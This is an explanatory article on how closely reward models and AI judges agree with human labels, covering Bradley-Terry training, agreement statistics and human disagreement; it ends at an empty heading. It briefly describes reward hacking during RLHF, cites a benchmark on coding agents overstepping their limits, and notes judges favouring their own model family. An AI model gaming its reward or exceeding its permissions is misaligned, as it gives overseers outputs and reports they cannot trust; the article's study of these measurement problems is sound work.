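# How Well Reward Models and AI Judges Agree with the Human Labels They Replace

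## What reward models and AI judges are, and which human labels they replace

Reward models and AI judges are computer models that score the output of other AI systems in place of people. A *human label* is a person's recorded judgement of an output, such as whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or whether a generated picture matches its description. A *reward model* is trained on human labels to give any new output a numerical score. An *AI judge* is a general language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images as input, that a developer prompts to score or compare outputs. This method is often called "LLM-as-a-judge". Some developers use simpler programs that apply fixed rules to an image. All of these are *automated scorers*. Developers use their scores both to evaluate AI systems and to train them, so differences between a scorer's judgements and people's can affect how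 the trained system behaves.

### Human labels

Most reward models learn from choices between two outputs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 such choices with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their labelers read a Reddit post and two short summaries of it, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The training formula used only which summary they preferred. For images, annotators in *Generation Navigator* (2026) compared two pictures side by side and chose left, right or a tie. These choices are relative, so the preferred answer may be wrong, and sometimes both answers are, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

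A rating puts one output on a scale. The summarisation labelers also rated single summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. In *GenExam* (2025), which tests image models on exam questions from academic subjects, five experts gave 250 images overall marks from 1 to 10.

A pass/fail verdict answers a yes/no question. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) uses a large collection of human verdicts on whether a summary was attributable to its source article. For images, three crowd workers in *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) answered one question: "Does the image present all the details described in the text correctly?"

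Researchers freely convert one type of label into another, for example turning ratings into choices by pairing the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. The number of people who contribute to each label also varies. Stiennon's team usually collected one judgement per comparison, while other groups take the majority of three annotators or the mean of five experts. A majority is more stable than one person's judgement, so two studies that both report "agreement with humans" may have measured it against labels of different reliability.

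### Automated scorers

To build a reward model, a developer usually takes a language model and adds a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and its answer. The labels are choices, though, and a choice contains no number. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Lambert starts from the assumption that every output has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, gives

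P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

The developer trains the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. A surprising label therefore changes the model more than an expected one, whether the labeler noticed something subtle or made a mistake.

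The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, and Stiennon and colleagues had to set a zero point themselves by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against interpreting the raw score as an absolute measure of value. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that even the probabilities are unnecessary, because a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly for later optimisation. On that view, the natural measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the output that people preferred gets the higher score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, say that most benchmarks for reward models report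 it, but doubt that it is enough.

An AI judge needs instructions but no such training. Lambert reprints an influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It contains the user's question, two answers, and instructions to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities while ignoring the order and length of the answers. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie. Developers can add a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for the task. One rubric has ten items for judging responses to a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The items range from a hard rule that the answer must contain exactly five artefacts to a looser principle that its language should stimulate curiosity.

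AI judges also apply rubrics to images. In *GenPuzzle* (2026), an image model must draw the solution to a puzzle, and the judge applies a rubric for that type of puzzle and flags doubtful cases for a person to review. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a vision-language model answers specific questions about the image, and ordinary code turns the answers into a score.

The distinction between reward models and AI judges is becoming less clear. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes "generative reward models". Like AI judges, these models write a critique along with their verdict, but developers train them specifically for this task.

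Fixed rules work for images whose prompts name things a program can check. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) builds prompts from templates that ask for things such as a certain number of objects or one object to the left of another. An object-detection model draws a box around each object it recognises and gives each box a confidence score. The program counts an object as present if its score exceeds 0.3. The threshold is 0.9 for counting tasks because the detector otherwise produced too many weak boxes. The program checks position by comparing the centres of the boxes. It checks colour by cutting out the object, greying out the background and having an image classifier choose the best-fitting colour word. An image passes only if every element passes, and the program gives a reason for each failure.

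*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to prompts that forbid something. For "a non-wooden bench", the image must show a bench that is not wooden. The rules also cover cases that a human labeler would probably never think about. If two objects are so nearly level that the program cannot determine which is higher, "A is above B" fails and "A is not above B" passes. The team tuned its thresholds on 140 images labeled by people, so the fixed rules also depend on human labels.

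### Where the scores go

The mildest use of these verdicts is to rank models. Ghosh and colleagues rank image models by an overall score, which they calculate by averaging the pass/fail verdicts within each of six tasks and then averaging the six results.

Scores can also filter training data, a procedure called rejection sampling. A developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, scores them all and trains the model further on the best. The developer can select the best answers to each prompt or the best across all prompts. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts with four answers each, taking the top answer per prompt keeps one answer to every prompt, and the lowest score among them is 0.6. Taking the top five overall keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another. Selecting across all prompts seems riskier with a reward model trained on pairs, because those pairs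 normally compare answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula then doesn't tie the scores for one prompt to the scores for another.

*Best-of-N* sampling uses the same generate-and-score routine without further training. The system generates N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Some chat products use related techniques in their expensive "Pro" tiers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leans on the score hardest. The model in training, called the policy, produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many thousands of times. Razin and colleagues spell out the assumption behind it. There is some true reward that reflects what people want, nobody can observe it directly, and developers maximise a *proxy score* in the hope that the true reward rises too. As a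 safeguard they keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the *reference policy*, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. In the summarisation work the full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the post, y the summary, r the reward model's score, and π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) the probabilities of that summary under the new policy and the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs. A summary that training had made 20 times as likely as before therefore lost 0.15 points. The charge keeps the policy's summaries close to the sort on which the reward model was trained, and it discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer. When the safeguard is too weak the result can be *reward hacking*, a rise in the proxy score that comes with a fall in what people wanted.

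AI judges enter this loop in two places. A developer can use the judge's verdict directly as the reward. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, an answer earns 1 if GPT-4o marks it correct and 0 otherwise. The judge can also supply the labels used to train a reward model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model did this by picking whichever of two answers better fitted a principle written by people.

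### Why developers replace people

The obvious reason to replace human labels with AI ones is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs around $1 or more, and an AI one less than a cent. The gap was smaller in 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that comparing two Reddit summaries cost $0.67 with a human annotator, excluding the cost of training annotators, and $0.06 with GPT-4.

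The number of labels needed matters at least as much. Stiennon's labelers spent thousands of hours on the training set, and the reinforcement learning then ran for 1 million episodes, each of which needed a score for a new summary. At $1 a label, human scoring would have cost about $1 million for one run. Most of those labels would have been of little use for the next run, since a different policy writes different summaries.

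Collecting human labels is also slow. Lambert says a typical contract for human preference data delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Elfatairy and colleagues had people label 600 images. Their detector program takes 0.78 seconds per image, or about 46 hours on one graphics processor for the 211,200 images in their benchmark.

Reward models and AI judges have not replaced human labelers entirely. Lambert reports that companies still see human data as a major technical advantage, and every claim that a scorer is good enough depends, directly or indirectly, on a comparison with human labels.

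### Two literatures and one question

Researchers were building automatic measures of text quality, called evaluation metrics, for years before reward models became popular. Gehrmann argues in a position paper that metrics and reward models do the same job, which is to score the quality of a generated output. But researchers in the two fields seldom cite each other. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words such as "metric" or "reward". Citations from one field to the other made up under 10% of the total, while reward-model papers cited their own field almost 40% of the time. Keyword matching is crude, and Gehrmann asks readers to treat the exact figures with caution, but the pattern held in every year and with smaller samples.

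Because of this separation, useful metrics can go untested. On a set of hard English-to-Chinese translation pairs, a small metric from 2022 picked the version that people had rated higher 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but the benchmark's original evaluation had not included any such metric. From Chinese into English, GPT-4o did better, with 77% to the metric's 59%. Gehrmann also found that a dedicated metric outperformed prompted judges on a summarisation test.

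In both literatures, a disagreement between a scorer and a person is hard to interpret, because the scorer may be wrong or people may disagree among themselves. Ghosh and colleagues found that their detector agreed with annotators on 83% of judgements across 1,200 images, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88%. On the 860 images where all five annotators gave the same verdict, the detector agreed with them 91% of the time. Its agreement on the other 340 images, where the annotators split, was therefore about 63%. Some of the shortfall is plainly the detector's error, and some arises because the annotators gave no single answer to match.

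The same detector program may be less reliable on newer images. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that the program had marked as incorrect and judged 190 of them correct. *EPIC* attributes this to a mismatch between the 2023 program and current image models, which seems likely. But the audit covered only images the program had rejected and compared one automated scorer with another, so part of the result could be due to GPT-5.5 being too lenient.

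When the scorer and the person disagree, the scorer may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the case may have no single right answer. A developer who trains on the scores sides with the scorer in every such disagreement, usually without reviewing the case. How this affects the trained system depends on which of the three explanations is correct.

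## What the agreement statistics measure and why they give different answers

How closely a scorer appears to agree with people depends on the statistic. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, compared an AI judge's marks on 30 human-written answers with the average marks of three human graders. The correlation was 0.76, the judge's marks were off by an average of 10.8 points out of 100, and Cohen's kappa on the pass/fail decision was 0.60. These figures differ because correlation measures whether the two sets of marks rise and fall together, average error measures how far apart they are, and kappa measures how often they agree on pass or fail, corrected for chance.

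### Pass/fail verdicts

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which the scorer and the person give the same verdict. It is easy to read, but two raters who pass nearly everything will agree often even if neither reads the answers. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if both raters kept their own pass rates but handed out their passes independently of each other. Suppose a person and a judge assess 100 answers:

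| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Person fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If a person and an AI judge each pass 90% of the answers and agree on 84% of them, their agreement is barely above chance. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. A program that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the person 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

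Now suppose each of them passes 50 answers, with both passing 42 and both failing 42. Agreement is still 84%, but expected chance agreement is now only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.68.

Some researchers distrust kappa because it drops steeply when one verdict dominates. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls this the "kappa paradox", citing Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990). *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for the same reason and uses statistics that define chance agreement differently. One of these, PABAK, treats both verdicts as equally likely, so chance agreement is always 50% and both examples above score 0.68. Another, Gwet's AC1, sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average pass rate, and gives the first example 0.80.

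These alternatives make the first judge look good, although it caught only two of the ten answers the person marked as failing. If the judge's job is to catch bad answers, 0.11 is the more useful number.

A low kappa is harder to interpret when one verdict is extremely rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with people on whether coding agents had overstepped their limits. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 in a category about reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 in two categories where violations were very rare. Suppose a person flags two runs out of 200 and the judge flags two different ones. They agree on 98% of the runs, but kappa is −0.01. The judge may be unable to detect violations, or it may usually detect them and have missed the only two in the sample. Whatever statistic is used, finding out which is true requires more examples of violations.

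Sometimes the rare verdict doesn't matter much. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines 26 comparisons between the chatbots Alpaca and GPT-3.5 on which the human raters were unanimous. The raters preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of them, and Claude 3 Sonnet preferred it in all of them. Chance-corrected agreement was slightly below zero, because a judge that always gives the same verdict doesn't distinguish between cases. Claude still identified the better chatbot, which may be all the developer wanted to know.

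The chance-corrected figure in that example was *Krippendorff's alpha*:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, which alpha estimates from all the raters' pooled labels. Alpha can handle more than two raters and missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can also treat a 1 against a 4 as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2. With two raters and plain verdicts, alpha is usually close to kappa, and it is 0.12 in the first example. Elangovan and colleagues point out that Krippendorff meant it for interchangeable raters whose errors are largely random. An AI judge's errors tend to be systematic, and alpha was not designed to detect systematic errors.

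### Which mistakes the judge makes

Neither percent agreement nor kappa shows the direction of the disagreements. In *ARE-bench* (2026), two AI judges, Qwen and DeepSeek, each gave 9,874 pass/fail verdicts on the same items, with 92.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.72. Of their 715 disagreements, 648 were items that Qwen passed and DeepSeek failed, so Qwen's pass rate was higher, at 88% compared with DeepSeek's 82%. These items have no human labels, so it is unknown which judge was more accurate.

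Two further statistics, *sensitivity* and *specificity*, separate the kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of the cases people flagged that the judge also flags, and specificity is the share of the cases people cleared that it also clears. If we count a failed answer as flagged, the judge in the first example has a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 91%, while in the second example both are 84%.

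Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend combining the two as Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. (Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, ranks judges identically.) One of their examples compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. The kappas in this table follow from their counts:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
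| Violations found, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Percent agreement and kappa favour Judge B, while J favours Judge A. Collot and colleagues' case for J starts from what the judge is for. If a model truly breaks the rule at rate x, the judge will report a rate of

y = sensitivity · x + (1 − specificity) · (1 − x)

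The reported difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by J. A true gap of 10 percentage points appears as about 6 points with Judge A and 5 with Judge B. The same equation can be used to correct a pass rate for judge error.

The argument holds if the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when a judge favours text from its own model family. J also weights the two kinds of error differently. With 917 safe responses and 83 violations, one missed violation lowers J as much as 11 false alarms. Judge A finds 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms. That is four per extra violation, fewer than 11, so Judge A has the higher J. A team that has to review every alarm by hand might still prefer Judge B.

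Sensitivity and specificity treat the human label as the truth, whereas kappa treats the person and the judge as two fallible raters. Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. Their view suits labels that experts have checked carefully, but it is harder to defend when a second person would often have chosen a different label.

### Ratings

For ratings on a scale, the most common statistic is *Pearson's r*:

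r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²]

where x_i is the human score for item i, y_i is the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, r is 1, and if there is no linear relationship it is 0.

*Spearman's rho* is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores, so it measures whether the two orders match even if the relationship is curved. *Kendall's tau* compares the items two at a time. If C pairs are in the same order for the person and the judge, and D pairs are in opposite orders, then for n items

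τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

Ties complicate both rank statistics. If people spread 100 items evenly over a five-point scale, 19% of the pairs are tied. A judge that used a finer scale and ordered all the remaining pairs correctly would get a tau of only 0.81. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties but would still reach only 0.90.

The choice among these statistics can change the conclusion. Elangovan and colleagues compared people's ratings of the relevance of summaries with those of G-Eval, a judge that uses GPT-4. Alpha was 0.25, tau was 0.47 and rho was 0.53. Using each side's mean rating instead of its median raised rho to 0.59. Alpha is lower partly because it also falls when one side rates higher overall than the other, which doesn't affect rank statistics.

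The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. The version that *BenGER* uses for a single rater is

ICC(2,1) = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error)

V_raters is the variation due to some raters being harsher than others, and V_error is what remains. ICC(2,k), the version for the average of k raters, divides both of these terms by k. *BenGER* found an ICC of 0.63 for a single grader and 0.84 for the average of three. The same judge will therefore usually correlate better with a panel's average than with one of its members.

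Researchers can calculate most of these statistics on single outputs, which gives *item-level* agreement. They can also average each AI system's scores first and compare the rankings of systems, which gives *system-level* agreement.

### What a correlation leaves out

Pearson's r ignores differences in average rating, so a judge that rates every answer exactly one point higher than people do on a five-point scale correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same rating. This constant difference doesn't matter for choosing the best of several answers, but it does matter when there is a fixed pass mark. Six judges in *BenGER* marked the same AI-written answers and ranked the 12 AI systems in nearly the same order, but the share of answers they passed ranged from 58% to 88%, depending on the judge.

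Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, designed a two-step test to catch judges of this kind. Three experts and 54 language models scored 1,994 answers against a reference answer, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. To pass the first step, a model's scores needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, and 36 models passed. Han and colleagues then calculated each model's average kappa with the individual experts and compared it with the experts' kappa with one another, which was 0.80. Twenty-three of the 36 models fell within the range of the experts' own agreement and 4 exceeded it, so 27 passed both steps.

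The paper motivates the second step with a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 too low. This judge has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The paper's results include a milder case, in which two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-mini-4B, both had correlations of 0.67 but had kappas of 0.53 and 0.62.

Even so, the kappa step made little difference to which judges passed. The 27 that passed are exactly the 27 with the highest correlations, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have picked the same ones. Perhaps a three-point scale and a reference answer leave little room for a judge to be consistently harsh. The kappa step would probably matter more on a 100-point scale with no reference answer, where judges can differ widely in how generous they are.

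Correlation also depends on which answers the researcher includes. Suppose a judge's score equals the human score plus a random error that is unrelated to quality. If s is the standard deviation of the human scores and e that of the error, then

r = s / √(s² + e²)

If a judge's error is 10 points, its correlation with human scores (r) is 0.45 when the standard deviation of the human scores is 5, 0.71 when it is 10, and 0.89 when it is 20, even though the judge is equally accurate in all three cases. A researcher who mixes very weak systems with very strong ones will therefore get a higher correlation than one who compares similar systems, although telling similar systems apart is often harder and more useful.

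### Choices between two outputs, and a conversion table

Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret. If the two outputs in each pair appear in random order, a guess is right half the time, so the score needs no further correction for chance.

The two answers have to appear in random order. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as better. The standard loading program always puts the better answer first, so the correct label is always "A" and every judge's kappa is 0, however accurate the judge is. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

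Ties between outputs can also distort a comparison between agreement statistics. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. A likely reason is that their percent agreement leaves out the comparisons people called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, the same judge had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, about what the kappa formula predicts. Norman and colleagues instead attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement, which they say is higher when the labels A, B and tie are balanced. But with three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77.

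With some assumptions, it is possible to convert one statistic into another. If there are no ties and accuracy covers all possible pairs, a share a of the pairs is in the right order and 1 − a is in the wrong order, so

τ = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

Converting Pearson's r requires the human and judge scores to be jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow a bell curve and that together they form an oval cloud when plotted. Pick two answers at random. The difference between their human scores and the difference between their judge scores also have correlation r. The judge orders the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign, and for jointly normal values the probability of that is

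a = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

| Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |

The table also applies to pass/fail verdicts if the person and the judge each pass the half of the answers they score highest. Percent agreement then equals the pairwise accuracy in the last column, and kappa equals tau.

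Real data rarely meet all these conditions. Benchmarks often select pairs with a clear winner, which raises accuracy above the figure in the table. Answers to the same prompt may differ less in quality than answers to different prompts, which lowers accuracy. A person choosing between two nearly equal answers may also choose differently the next day. The table is therefore useful for rough comparisons between studies. For example, it shows that a correlation of 0.5 means getting about one pair in three wrong.

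### Agreeing with oneself

Some studies report how often a judge repeats its own verdict. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured this separately from agreement with people. A small GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two judges small enough to run locally scored each one three times.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
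|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson's r with people | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Spearman's rho with people | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

LLaMA repeated its own scores more often than Qwen but was further from the human scores. Subtracting 23 points from all of LLaMA's scores would remove its average overscoring but leave its correlation at 0.28. According to the conversion table, each judge would put a random pair of answers in the human order only about 60% of the time. Qwen's average error is clearly smaller, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two errors are far apart. Its correlation is also higher, but the intervals for the correlations overlap heavily, so that difference may be due to chance.

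All the answers came from one weak model, so they may have varied little in quality, which could have lowered both correlations. That probably isn't the full explanation, because the nine people saw clear differences between the same answers. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, which is very high for a task that includes writing and reasoning. The correlations also differed widely by subject. LLaMA's was 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics, though each subject had only 60 answers.

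Norman and colleagues found the same pattern in pairwise judging. Qwen 3 8B scored highest of the judges they tested for repeatability, at 0.992 out of 1, but it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs when they swapped the order of the answers. They ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so the high repeatability was partly a result of that setting.

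### Verbal labels

Many papers describe kappa values with a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. It labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* uses the scale but notes that Landis and Koch themselves called its divisions arbitrary. Other cut-offs are no better grounded. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement and adds that the threshold in many texts is 0.80.

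*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, advises against such labels for three reasons. How much agreement a task needs depends on what is at stake, people apply the scale to statistics it was not made for, and a label hides the uncertainty in the estimate. The last two problems appear in this section's first example, where the same 100 answers show "slight" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by PABAK. With only ten failed answers, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about −0.14 to 0.36, or from "poor" to "fair".

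Han and colleagues had a better standard, the kappa of 0.80 between their experts. It comes from people doing the same task on the same answers, and it would be lower on tasks where people agree less.

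## How far people agree with one another, and what that limits

People who judge the same AI outputs often disagree, which limits how well any scorer can match their labels. In the data that trained the reward models for OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers chose the same summary as the researchers 73% of the time and as each other 72% of the time. These labelers had completed paid training and could discuss difficult cases with the researchers in a shared chat room.

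The researchers did not agree much more among themselves. Two of them chose the same summary about 65% of the time when both were sampled at random from one trained model, and about 80% of the time when a person had written one of the summaries. On pairs they had discussed, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion probably brought out details that one of them had missed, but people who discuss a case may also defer to each other.

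### Why two people give different labels

Two people may give different labels because one was careless, because they want different things, or because one had no settled preference and made one up on the spot. The easiest way to find carelessness and made-up preferences is to look for people who disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PRISM, a dataset of chatbot answers that people scored out of 100. It reports 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart.

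The researchers attributed four of the 44 cases (9%) to careless or confused reading. One annotator scored an answer that only repeated the prompt at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. In 25 cases (57%), the researchers concluded that the person had no real preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They judged that another 14 (32%) were preferences constructed on the spot. One person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The last case looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

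These shares describe only the 44 inconsistent cases, and they depend on how the researchers read each case. A person who scores a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 may not be trying. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) provides some support, since people who passed both of its attention checks agreed on the better of two arguments only 56% of the time.

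Wording also affects people's answers. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The two requests aren't identical, but the difference seems too small to explain a 100-point gap.

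Political scientists have known about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and gave an answer to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than answering an abstract political question. They expect the problem to be worst for value judgements, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

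People have real differences of preference when they see the same qualities in two answers but weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had seven raters compare 21 pairs of answers chosen because people disagreed about them. The raters agreed on the overall winner only 57.6% of the time, but they agreed 92.8% of the time on which answer was better on individual attributes. That average may hide disagreement about some of the most important attributes. In a parallel test with AI judges, agreement was high on harmfulness but only 64% on factual accuracy.

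One of the summarisation pairs involved a similar trade-off. A bride-to-be had written about her anxiety over shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary covered more of the post but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses, while the other was accurate but left out most of her situation. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second, and neither group clearly made a mistake.

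If such differences are real, a person's past choices should help predict their next ones. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested this with 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators. An AI judge given examples of a person's earlier labels and reasoning predicted that person's choices up to 9.9 percentage points more accurately than a judge given no examples. Some of that gain may come from having any examples, even another person's.

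Annotators who seem to have different preferences may instead be reading the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently for months. Clearer instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) rewrote the rules for one text-classification task, and agreement among the three human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

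Collecting more labels averages out careless mistakes, but it doesn't settle real differences of preference. Removing inconsistent annotators is also risky, because those who remain may judge differently. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, since the more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model, though in the summarisation study, leaving out the workers with poorer agreement did not help.

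### The limit on agreement

Suppose that one output in each pair really is better. A human voter picks it with probability v and the judge picks it with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = qv + (1 − q)(1 − v)

If the voter is right 75% of the time (v = 0.75), a perfect judge agrees with the voter 75% of the time, because it disagrees whenever the voter makes a mistake. A judge that is right 70% of the time agrees with the voter 60% of the time (52.5% when both are right plus 7.5% when both are wrong). Noise in the labels therefore halves both judges' lead over guessing, from 50 points to 25 and from 20 points to 10. In general, label noise multiplies the lead by 2v − 1.

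| Voter is right (v) | Two voters agree | Perfect judge agrees with a voter | Judge right 70% of the time agrees with a voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 54% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 68% |

The second column is the *human ceiling*, which is how well one person agrees with others on the same items. The name is slightly misleading, because a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the average person can exceed it. The third column shows the actual limit.

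We don't observe v directly, but we can estimate it from how often labelers agree with each other. If they agree 72% of the time, as they did in Stiennon and colleagues' study, then v² + (1 − v)² = 0.72 and v is about 0.83. A perfect judge would therefore match a single labeler about 83% of the time. We can check this estimate against another result from the same study. With v = 0.83, the majority of three labelers should be right about 92% of the time and agree with a researcher who is as accurate as one labeler about 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

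The estimate assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that half the pairs are obvious and people choose at random on the rest. Two people would agree 75% of the time, and the formula would then give a limit of 85%. The true limit would be 75%, because no judge can match random choices more than half the time on average. A majority of three would be no easier to match than one person in this case. The gain that Stiennon's team saw therefore suggests that their pairs were not split this way.

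The derivation fails when neither answer is better. If 60% of people honestly prefer answer A, then "better" can only mean "more popular". A judge that always picks A counts as perfect under the formula, even though it disagrees with 40% of people. Collecting more votes makes the 60% estimate more precise, but it doesn't mean the other 40% are mistaken.

The limit also fails when the judge and the people make the same mistakes. If a judge and a voter are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 62.5% of pairs. If they are wrong on exactly the same pairs, perhaps because both favor long answers, they agree on all of them. If they are never wrong on the same pair, they agree on half. A reward model can learn the mistakes in its human labels, so even an imperfect one may score above the limit for a perfect judge.

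### The limit on correlations

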